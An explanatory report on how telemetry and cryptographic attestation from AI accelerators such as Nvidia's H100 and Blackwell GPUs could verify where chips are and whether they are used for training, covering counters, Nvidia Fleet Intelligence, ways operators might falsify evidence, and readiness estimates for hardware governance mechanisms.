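# Hardware telemetry from AI chips as a means of verifying where they are installed and how they are used

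## AI chips, their telemetry and what a verifier wants to know

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs. An accelerator takes measurements while it runs, such as its power draw, temperature and memory traffic, and sends them to the software that manages the data centre. Engineers call these readings telemetry and use them to find failing parts and idle machines.

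Since about 2023 researchers have also been studying whether telemetry might help verify promises about AI chips, such as a company's promise to a regulator that its chips are still in Norway, or a government's promise to a rival that it is not training a larger model. The operator, which owns or runs the chips, makes the promise, and the verifier checks it. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, a treaty body or another state. Ordinary telemetry is weak evidence because it reaches the verifier through computers that the operator controls. With silicon-rooted telemetry, the chip signs its readings with a secret key fixed inside it, so a distant verifier can tell which chip they came from and whether anyone has altered them since.

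The US Congress is considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The act would require exported AI chips to come with some means of verifying whether they have been diverted (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In July 2026, a letter from employees of AI companies called for internationally coordinated tools that could verify a slowdown in AI development (Fortune, 2026).

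### Inside an AI server

A data-centre server usually holds several AI chips and an ordinary computer that directs them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a large training job uses these chips. The model has too many weights (a neural network's adjustable numbers) to fit in one chip's memory, so the software splits them into shards, puts one on each chip and updates every shard after each training step. Once the server has left the factory, different parties control its different layers.

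| Layer | What it does | Who controls it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | Does the arithmetic; holds the secret key | The maker fixed the circuits; the owner has the object in hand |
| High-bandwidth memory | Holds the weights and the data in use | Whoever runs the program |
| Firmware | Starts the chip, manages it, collects readings | The maker signs it; the owner decides when to update |
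| Host computer | Loads programs and reads the telemetry | The owner |
| Links between chips | Carry partial results from chip to chip | The owner, who chooses cables and switches |
| Data centre | Supplies power, cooling and the outside network | The owner or a landlord |

The maker keeps only limited control over a chip once an owner has it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks the maker's signature on its firmware at start-up. An owner therefore cannot easily load home-made firmware, but can delay installing a new version. Shavit had already worried that an operator might run old firmware until shortly before an inspection. The chip's measurements also have to pass through firmware, host and network before they reach anyone outside, and the owner controls most of that route. Ansari points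 out that engineers designed today's performance counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, make the more pessimistic assumption that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, so they look for signs of use that might help even when the host and the chip are both suspect.

### Training, inference and other work

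The same accelerator can be used for training, inference and non-AI work. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until the model performs well, and the largest runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of a trained model, for instance to answer a question. Non-AI work that runs well on these chips includes climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling.

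Regulators care whether chips are training a model because training produces new and more capable models. Once the weights exist, anyone who holds them can copy them undetectably, and Shavit notes that inference needs far less communication between chips than training does, so a copied model can run on consumer hardware that nobody monitors. This is a reason to intervene at the training stage, which would also let states keep the benefits of the AI they already have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposed agreement that permits inference on existing models and prohibits large-scale training. A verifier of that agreement must distinguish training from inference and non-AI computing, even when the training is disguised. The test data in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) include 93 training workloads, 59 of them deliberately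 made to look like inference or non-AI work, along with 40 workloads of real inference and 19 of non-AI computing.

The line between training and inference is getting harder to justify as a basis for policy, however well a classifier can tell them apart. A developer can make a model more capable by using more computing for each answer, which is inference. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, according to a figure Ansari cites. In reinforcement learning, a model under training spends much of its time generating answers, so training and inference run side by side.

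### Early proposals

Shavit gave the first detailed design for using the chips themselves to check whether AI training follows the rules. The firmware would pause the chip at random moments, copy the shard of weights in the chip's memory and store a hash, a short code that only that exact data would produce. The moments have to be random, or an operator could swap in innocent weights just before each one. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run and show that the recorded training produces the hashed weights. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

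Random sampling makes this practical. If a forbidden run used a share *q* of the chips, and each of those chips carries evidence of it, then *s* random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*. For a run on 1% of the chips, about 230 checks give a 90% chance. Shavit used a fuller version of the formula, which allows for chips that happened to store nothing, to estimate the checks needed in a hard case. Inspectors would need a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days, a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips worldwide. This would take about 232,000 checks a year, or about 232 inspectors each checking a thousand chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

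The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, widened the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". It based its case on features already in commercial use. iPhones refuse to run unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The report conceded that commercial versions rarely protect against a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware, and estimated that hardening them would take 18 months to four years. Later that year Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which an extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor the accelerator's instructions and data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*,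 count on-chip checks as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

Opinions differ widely on whether any of this can work between rival states. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* records expert estimates for hardware mechanisms in particular, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The two findings are compatible because a treaty can rely on inspectors and sensors where the chips are inadequate.

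### What a verifier may ask

A verifier may want to know whether a chip is genuine, where it is, which other chips it connects to, how much it has computed, and whether that work was training. These are separate questions, and answering one may not help answer the others. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise treat location, cluster configuration and the properties of a workload as separate problems with separate mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

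To enforce export controls, a verifier first needs to know where the chips are. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but neither exporters nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export, as CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Tracking AI Chips*, treats diversion to China as beyond dispute and its volume as unknown. It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have had too little attention. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides verification into end-location, end-user and end-use. Sensors on a chip cannot identify who is behind a shell company, and for the end-user the paper turns to company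 records and checks on customers.

To check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, a verifier needs to know how many operations were used to train it. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ until it was revoked in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 116,000 chip-days. Because each chip can count only its own operations, the verifier must also know which chips worked together on a model to calculate its total. Ansari cites a calculation that an operator could present the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

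To enforce a treaty that limits training, a verifier must answer all of these questions, for undeclared chips as well as declared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. Telemetry is relevant mainly to the monitored chips. The eight treaty proposals they reviewed also focus mostly on monitored chips, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous models come to need fewer chips.

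### Three kinds of operator

How far a verifier can trust a chip's report depends on what the operator can do to the machine. A cloud tenant controls only the software it runs on the rented chips, not the host or the firmware. It can restructure a job to resemble something else or split it across several providers, but the cloud company can give the verifier a second account of how the chips were used.

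A chip's owner controls the host computer and can block reports, alter them in transit, replay old ones, run outdated firmware, and open the server to attach instruments to the circuit board. A large AI company with its own data centres is usually in this position, which makes verification much harder than in the cloud case. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's signing and firmware checks.

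A state with a semiconductor laboratory can read a chip's circuits with fine probes or rewire them with a focused ion beam. Ansari, who grades adversaries similarly (commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups, nation-states), doubts that even a state could do this to thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger from a state is a backdoor planted during design, manufacture or packaging, which would affect a whole production run. A state can also press several companies into lending chips to one project, so that no single company's share looks suspicious.

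An operator's willingness to be caught matters as well as its strength. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", an operator that cheats only if it can still appear compliant. Physical signs of tampering would deter such an operator if inspectors sometimes checked for them, but they would do little to deter one that no longer cares what the verifier thinks.

### Six conditions for a report to support a claim

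Reports from chips support an operator's claim only if they come from genuine chips, are untampered, fresh and informative about the claim, cover all the relevant chips, and are acceptable to both sides. Meeting some of these conditions well does not make up for failing another.

Smuggling cases show how simpler checks can fail. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Requiring a signature from a key inside the chip would defeat this trick, because a replica with the right stickers could not produce one. CNAS reported another case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local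 data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. The chips were genuine and in the right place during the inspection, but the evidence of their location was out of date once they were moved.

An honest, recent report can also be ambiguous. High, steady power draw is consistent with both a training run and a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm. Tampering is the broadest of the six worries because it can happen at any layer between the sensor and the verifier, including in firmware that the verifier cannot read.

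Whether telemetry is acceptable depends partly on technology and partly on politics. The operator has to accept what the report discloses, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even location or total computing capacity could reveal strategic information. The verifier also has to trust whoever made the chip. Because a state may fear a secret backdoor in a rival's hardware, the board wants several countries to audit the components together.

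Completeness is the easiest condition to overlook, because reports from registered chips cannot reveal that unregistered ones exist. Suppose an operator has registered 10,000 accelerators and claims that it has trained no model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Every registered chip sends a signed report each hour. The keys are real, nobody has altered the readings, each report answers that hour's challenge, the counters clearly show inference, and both governments agreed to the format. But the operator has also bought 3,000 unregistered H100-class chips through a shell company and installed them in another building. Running at 40% of full speed, they train a model that passes 10²⁵ operations after about 97 days. The operator's claim is then false even though every report is true, and random sampling from the register would not expose it, however large the sample.

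Such a reserve is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities of only 15% of them, in an effort aimed at large sites. The 10,000 reports support a narrower claim, that the chips that sent them did no such training. To extend that claim to the whole operator, the verifier needs evidence about chips that send no reports.

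## What an accelerator can measure about itself

A registered accelerator already produces dozens of readings about itself. Nvidia chose most of them for maintenance, and some have misleading names, so a verifier has to learn what each one means before relying on it.

Software on the host obtains the readings through two Nvidia interfaces. The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) returns individual readings on request, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi prints them. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects readings continuously and also uses the GPU's performance counters, circuits that count events such as the clock cycles in which a unit was busy. AMD's equivalent lacks some readings relevant to verification. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* marks the activity of the matrix-multiplying units as unsupported on every platform, and traffic over the host connection as an upcoming feature. A rule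 based on Nvidia's counters would therefore need changes to apply to AMD chips.

### Identity, firmware and configuration

Every Nvidia data-centre GPU has a serial number and a longer identifier called a UUID. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists what its fleet-monitoring software gathers and why, gives warranty claims and inventory as the reasons for reading the serial number. An occasional mistake does little harm for those purposes. Several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, so Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi recommends the UUID. The fleet software also listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs until a fix in version 1.3, according to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*.

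An identifier shows which chip a report is supposed to be about, but anyone who has read the identifier once can type it into a false report. A verifier therefore needs a signature made with that chip's key, which is the only evidence that the chip took part in producing the report.

The host can also read the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, along with settings such as the current power limit. These rarely change, so monitoring software only needs to collect them occasionally. They arrive as plain text, and an operator could modify the driver to return whatever version the verifier expected. Recent chips offer stronger evidence about firmware because they can measure the code they have loaded and sign the result.

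### Power, temperature and clocks

The power readings come from sensors built into the GPU card that measure electrical current. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external instrument for measuring power, describes two long-standing complaints about the built-in sensors. NVML returned only averages until Nvidia added instantaneous readings with driver version 530 in May 2023. The sensors also update so slowly that some researchers have had to make their test programs run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough samples.

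*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and found that power readings on the A100 and H100 cover only 25% of the running time. Suppose a program draws 700 watts for a quarter of each cycle and 200 watts for the rest, an average of 325 watts. nvidia-smi would show 700 watts if the sensor always sampled the busy quarter, and 200 if it always missed it. An ordinary program would probably drift in and out of sync with the sensor, so the errors would average out over a long run. An operator who wanted to hide how a chip was used could try to keep the two synchronized so that the readings stayed wrong.

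Over long periods, a verifier would prefer to use the energy counter, which records total energy in millijoules, but it resets to zero whenever someone reloads the driver. A GPU drawing a steady 700 watts uses 504 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. If the operator reloads the driver after day 20, the counter shows only 168 kilowatt-hours on day 30, the same as if the chip had been switched off for the first 20 days.

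Separate sensors measure the temperature of the processor and its memory. Other readings give the clock frequency and how long, in nanoseconds, heat or an external power limit has slowed the GPU. All of these depend on the building as well as the workload. The same job runs hotter in a poorly cooled hall, and an operator can deliberately lower the power limit. The clock frequency is still worth collecting because several measures of activity are fractions of clock cycles and are hard to interpret without it.

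### Utilisation and memory use

"GPU utilisation" is probably the easiest reading to misunderstand. Nvidia's reference page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period when at least one kernel was running. A kernel is a function that a program runs on the GPU, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A kernel that uses a small part of the chip therefore counts as much as one that uses all of it. "Memory utilisation" is likewise the percentage of time when the GPU's memory was being read or written. It does not show how full the memory is, which a separate reading gives in megabytes.

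DCGM's counters are more informative. An Nvidia GPU consists largely of repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (the A100 has 108), and DCGM averages activity over all of them. A kernel that runs continuously on a fifth of the multiprocessors produces 100% GPU utilisation but only 20% multiprocessor activity. A kernel that fills the whole chip for a fifth of the time also produces 20%, so multiprocessor activity alone is not enough to tell the two apart. Nvidia's *Profiling* guide says that a multiprocessor counts as active even while its threads are waiting for data from memory.

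Tensor activity is the measurement closest to the operation count that a verifier of a compute threshold needs. It is the fraction of cycles in which the chip's tensor cores were busy. Tensor cores multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in AI models. In Nvidia's demonstration, an A100 performing about 253 trillion half-precision (16-bit) operations a second showed tensor activity of about 93%. To convert this percentage into a number of operations, the verifier also needs the clock frequency and the number format, since a chip generally does more operations per cycle on shorter numbers.

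DCGM returns these values once a second by default and ten times a second at most, as averages over the interval. On some older chips, the counters share hardware. The V100, for example, cannot measure multiprocessor activity and tensor activity at the same time, so DCGM alternates between them and estimates both. Reading the counters requires administrator rights on the host, so a verifier needs the operator's cooperation. An administrator can also pause collection to run a developer's profiling tool. DCGM then returns blanks for every GPU that the same service manages, so a blank may have an innocent explanation.

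Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML has offered similar measurements without DCGM. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, tested these measurements for four weeks on 208 H100s in ordinary use at RWTH Aachen University. The counters run continuously, and software compares two samples taken at least a tenth of a second apart, so the measurements include short bursts of work between samples. GPU utilisation from these counters had a correlation of 0.86 with power draw, compared with 0.79 for the sampled figure that nvidia-smi prints. The correlation for multiprocessor utilisation was 0.95.

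The Aachen team also saw values that looked impossible, with the multiprocessors busy for a larger share than the GPU as a whole. The multiprocessor figure was a share of clock cycles, while the GPU figure was a share of time. An idle GPU slows its clock, so idle periods contain fewer cycles and count for less in the multiprocessor figure. Raw readings for two measures differed from those of a precise profiling tool by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points. Correcting for clock speed reduced these errors to about 2 and 1 points. A verifier could make the same correction, but only if the clock readings had not been falsified.

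### Traffic to the host and to other chips

One set of counters records data moving in and out of a GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a card and its host, and another covers NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between GPUs. DCGM reports the average number of bytes per second in each direction, so a gigabyte sent in a single burst gives the same reading as a gigabyte spread evenly over the same second. The NVLink totals do not identify the GPU at the other end, and the PCIe totals do not distinguish traffic with the host from traffic with another device.

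Nvidia's documents also give conflicting definitions of the NVLink figure. The *Profiling* guide excludes protocol headers, the addressing information that accompanies each packet, while the *Data Collection Rationale* includes them. The difference need not matter to an engineer looking for a bottleneck, but a government would have to resolve it before writing a limit in bytes into an agreement.

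### Faults and resets

A GPU's memory uses error-correcting codes, which can repair one wrong bit and detect two. Of the two running counts of these errors, the volatile count restarts when the driver reloads, according to Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, while the aggregate count persists and can only rise. For more serious faults, the driver on the host logs a numbered event called an Xid error. Nvidia's *Device Queries* also lists an NVML query that returns the total seconds a GPU has had a driver loaded.

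Lifetime totals are useful to a verifier because they cover the time between reports. If a chip's driver-loaded time rises by 2.6 million seconds over 30 days, the chip was switched on and ready for work for almost the whole period, even if a week of reports is missing. The total does not show what the chip was doing. A low error count is weaker evidence of how much a chip was used, because a healthy chip can run under heavy load for a long time without faults.

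### Measured in silicon, relayed by software

Most of these readings begin in hardware but pass through software before they reach a verifier. Suppose that a GPU's sensor measures 650 watts. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page for its monitoring software, the driver reads the GPU, NVML queries the driver, DCGM queries NVML, and a program called an agent collects the result and exports it. All of this software runs on the operator's computer, so an operator with administrator rights could change 650 to 150 in the driver or the agent, or discard the reading and send an old one. Encrypting the connection from the agent to the verifier would keep outsiders from altering the number in transit, but the operator could still change it before it is encrypted.

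A chip can therefore measure a value without proving to a verifier that the reported value is the one it measured. To provide that proof, it has to sign the reading before the host receives it. Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress its counters. With signed readings, the verifier would no longer have to trust the driver, the agent or the network. The readings could still be wrong, because the chip would also sign a false number from a tampered-with sensor.

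### Nvidia Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, handles both kinds of evidence. Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, describing it as optional and customer-installed and stating that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free to data-centre customers.

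The customer installs an agent on each server. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can check what it collects. Besides the GPU readings, it gathers the server's operating system, processor type, disk serial numbers and network addresses. It sends all this data to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows the customer an inventory, graphs and alerts, and keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The agent is read-only, so Nvidia cannot use it to slow down or switch off a chip.

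The service supported the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations at its general release, and version 1.4 added the older A100 and the Ada Lovelace cards. Its cryptographic check of a GPU's integrity works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Nvidia's release announcement. In the agent's installation notes, Nvidia also limits the check to systems not running in confidential-computing mode, which isolates and encrypts a workload. The H100 also has a signing key, so its exclusion is a limit of this product rather than of the chip.

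| Output | Where it originates | Who signs it | Default interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, clocks, activity, traffic and error counts | Mostly GPU sensors and counters | No one; the host relays them | 1 minute |
| Serial numbers, UUIDs, driver and VBIOS versions | GPU and host | No one; the host relays them | 1 hour |
| Firmware measurements | GPU | The GPU, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | 24 hours |
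| Inventory report as a PDF | Nvidia's cloud service | Nvidia | On request |

The chip signs only one of these outputs, the firmware measurements. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the individual checks, which include checks of the signatures on the chip's report and on the reference files for the driver and VBIOS. A pass is good evidence that a genuine GPU has the firmware Nvidia expects, but it doesn't confirm the power readings, which the agent sends separately and unsigned.

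Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request a PDF inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature shows that Nvidia's service issued the report and that nobody has edited it since. The report could still mislead a regulator, because if the operator falsified a serial number before the agent sent it, Nvidia would sign the false number.

Operators also have much control over what the agent sends. The settings in Nvidia's *Configuration* guide let them switch off the metrics, selected groups of readings or the integrity check, and lengthen the reporting interval from a minute to a day. Another setting specifies the network address where the agent looks for DCGM. In principle, an operator could run a program at that address that returns invented readings in DCGM's format, or rewrite the open-source agent.

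According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent joins the service by exchanging a customer's key for a token, which it stores on the host. The token links incoming data to an account but doesn't prove which chip produced them. At the same step, the operator can enter a "compute zone", a label for the machine's location. At a site with no outside connection, the agent can write its readings to ordinary text files, which anyone can edit. These choices suit customers who want accurate information about their own machines. A regulator checking an unwilling operator could rely only on the signed firmware measurements, which don't record what work the chips did.

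### Signals that chips do not yet offer

A chip built for verification would mostly need to protect the readings it already takes, and would need few new sensors. The first step would be a tamper-evident log, in which the chip stores each reading with a hash of the previous entry and then signs the latest hash. Deleting or editing an entry would break the chain of hashes from that point on. The chip would have to keep the latest hash and an entry number in storage that the host cannot write to. Otherwise the operator could restore an earlier copy of the log and continue from there.

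Totals that nobody can reset would solve the problem with the energy counter. Persistent totals are possible, since the aggregate memory-error count is already one. The counters that Wassermann and colleagues studied also accumulate continuously, but Nvidia exposes only the percentages calculated between two samples, not the raw counts. With a signed lifetime total of tensor-core cycles, a verifier that had received no data for a month could still put an upper limit on the AI arithmetic the chip had done in that time.

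A chip could also count operations by number format. NVML on Hopper separates ordinary instructions into integer and 16-, 32- and 64-bit floating-point work, and tensor-core activity into integer, half and double precision. These figures are still percentages, and none is specific to 8-bit floating point, which the H100's tensor cores process about twice as fast as half precision. An hour at 50% tensor activity on an H100 could therefore mean about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸. If a legal threshold is set in operations regardless of format, the verifier could be wrong by a factor of two for this reason alone.

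Today's traffic counters record only the volume of data entering a chip, but hashes could help identify the data. Petrie and colleagues proposed an extra "guarantee processor", reviewed by Ansari, that would hash training data as it enters the chip. The operator could later hand over a dataset, and the verifier would recompute the hashes to check that it was the one used. The hashes would not describe the data, and changing a single character would produce a mismatch, so the operator would have to keep an exact copy. All traffic would also have to pass through the extra processor, and Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the accelerator.

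### How close the missing mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates them on a four-point readiness scale, and a mechanism can appear at two levels if one version is easier than another.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A product or working prototype exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
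| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, location checks in software, attestation with commercial hardware |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, with no working prototype | On-chip metering of operations, data hashes from a guarantee processor, attestation that resists a state |
| Speculative | No clear route to a product | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

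The taxonomy, which dates from April 2026, rates attestation with commercial hardware as "near-term". That now looks too cautious. Fleet Intelligence, released a month later, lets owners of Blackwell GPUs run attestation every day for free, so it is deployable today for checking firmware. But Fleet Intelligence provides no evidence that we are any closer to attestation that could withstand a state with the chip in its own laboratory.

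On-chip metering is harder to rate because Ansari puts three designs under one heading. The first would scatter small security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of permitted work. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that defences against physical attacks would make the blocks larger. The second design does the metering in a guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The third and cheapest reuses the counters that GPUs already have, and Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined operator.

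"Requires R&D" is a fair rating for the first two designs, but it is too pessimistic for reusing existing counters where operators cooperate, since the Aachen team has already run such counters on a working cluster for weeks. Ansari recommends these counters for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies and would reserve guarantee processors for treaties, which would mean a longer wait. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for development, and Ansari cites another four years after that before enough of the new chips are in use. Work that began at the end of 2026 would reach that point in the middle of 2032 at the earliest.

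## How a chip signs evidence for a distant verifier

The daily firmware check in Fleet Intelligence is an example of attestation, in which a device sends a distant party a signed statement about its identity and state. Attestation combines hashes, short codes that identify exact data, with digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce for each message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A chip can send a short hash instead of many megabytes of firmware, and sign it so that the verifier can detect whether someone replaced it on the way.

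### From a fused key to a verdict

Nvidia has published only an outline of how its GPUs sign evidence for a distant verifier. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) filled in much of the detail for the H100 by intercepting messages between the GPU and Nvidia's software and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

In the factory, Nvidia burns a different secret key into each chip's fuses, which cannot be changed afterwards. A small security processor on the GPU can use this key, but the host cannot read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. On the H100, this certificate is one of five in a chain that ends at Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier must already trust. The GPU and its driver supply all five, but the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own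 copy. Otherwise, an operator could create a fake root certificate and use it to sign a chain of false ones.

Each time the GPU starts, it performs a measured boot. The first code to run is fixed in the silicon. It hashes the next piece of firmware, records the hash and hands over control, and each stage does the same for the one after it. Some designs keep the record in a register *R* that firmware can extend but never overwrite:

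*R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A tampered stage can add its own entries but cannot remove the one the previous stage made about it.

When the H100 starts up, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, a step known as secure boot. This check might accept an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. The verifier could tell from the recorded hash which version ran.

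The GPU then mixes its fused secret with the firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, and certifies it with the first key. Altered firmware would produce a different attestation key, so it cannot sign with the approved version's key.

The verifier first sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU puts the nonce in a report and signs the report with its attestation key. On the H100, the report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also contains a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier finds the reference manifests for those versions and compares their hashes with the ones in the report. It also checks with Nvidia's revocation service whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the certificates. The GPU passes if all the checks succeed.

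### A worked exchange

Suppose a regulator wants to check a registered B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU. The regulator sends a random 32-byte nonce and gets an answer two seconds later. The values below are fictional, but most of the fields follow a sample result from Intel (2026), whose attestation service also handles Nvidia GPUs.

| Field | Value | What the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 7c19…e4b2 | It is the number the regulator has just sent |
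| Chip identity | 4410…8837 | The chip is on the register |
| Device certificate | Status "good" | It leads to Nvidia's root, and Nvidia has not revoked it |
| Firmware version | 97.00.E2.00.14 | The version is recent enough |
| Firmware hash, record 9 | a41f…07d3 | The manifest has the same hash |
| Debug access | Disabled | Debugging tools cannot get at the chip's internal state |
| Signature | 5be0…91aa | It fits the report and the certified key |

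An operator might try to fake a chip, perhaps with a program that returns the right values. The program could copy a real chip's certificate, which is public, but it would not have the matching private key, so the signature check would fail.

An operator with a genuine chip might try to alter its firmware. Secure boot should prevent the altered version from loading. If the operator bypassed secure boot, the preceding stage would still record a different hash, such as b93c…5180, which would not match the manifest. This defence works only if the code that takes the measurements is sound.

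A third trick is to replay a report the chip signed yesterday, before the operator changed the firmware. That report contains yesterday's nonce, and if the operator edits the nonce, the signature no longer matches the report.

The regulator has to choose the nonce itself. In one of Intel's workflows, which attests a GPU without its host processor, the client software generates the nonce. That is reasonable for a customer checking a rented machine, but an operator reporting to a regulator could generate nonces in advance and store the GPU's signed responses. Nvidia's result includes a "nonce match" field, which confirms only that the report contains the nonce someone gave the GPU. A regulator that receives this result must still check that the nonce is the one it sent.

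None of these checks defeats a relay, in which the operator forwards the challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else. In a June talk on attesting whole racks, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) included relay and substitution attacks among the challenges in binding separate components into one trusted system. The chip's identity helps, because a regulator that expects chip 4410…8837 would reject an answer from any other chip. But if the operator has moved that chip to another country, the chip can answer from there and pass every check in the table.

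### Nvidia's attestation service

In Fleet Intelligence, the agent on the server collects evidence from the running GPU and sends it to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. The service makes the comparisons and returns a token signed by Nvidia. An operator can forward the token to a regulator, which can confirm that it came from Nvidia and that nobody has edited it.

Nvidia calls its lists of correct values Reference Integrity Manifests. It generates one with each build of the driver and another with each build of the VBIOS. According to Nvidia, the evidence covers the firmware, the hardware configuration, the state of the chip after start-up, some states and settings during operation, and the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU.

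The token gives an overall result of true or false, and version 3.0 of Nvidia's format also has 31 detailed fields for each GPU. These fields let a regulator apply its own policy, such as rejecting any chip that has debug access enabled or firmware more than six months old.

A regulator also has to decide what to do when a chip fails a check. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security standards, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that one bad signal could wrongly condemn machines worth millions. If a regulator checked 10,000 chips a day and 0.1% failed because of software bugs, it would have to investigate ten false alarms a day, and a cheating operator could blame its own failures on the same bugs.

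Nvidia first developed GPU attestation for confidential computing on the Hopper generation, but its current open-source toolkit works with or without confidential computing. An H100 owner can therefore obtain attestation in confidential mode, though not through Fleet Intelligence. In Nvidia's documentation, an outdated description of one field limits valid chips to the Ampere and Hopper generations, but Intel's sample shows two Blackwell GPUs passing the same check.

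### Standards for other makers

A regulator would find it hard to cover a data centre with chips from several makers if it had to learn a different procedure for each maker. Four open efforts would help other makers offer compatible attestation.

| Name | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) | A common set of messages for requesting certificates and signed measurements from a device and opening an encrypted session with it |
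| DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) | A method of deriving keys from a chip's secret and its firmware, so that changed firmware gets a different key |
| RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) | Common names for the roles: the attester produces evidence, the verifier judges it and the relying party acts on the result |
| Caliptra | An open-source root of trust that makers can build into their own chips |

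The RATS roles, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), help show who trusts whom. When a regulator accepts a token from Nvidia's service, Nvidia is the verifier and the regulator is only the relying party.

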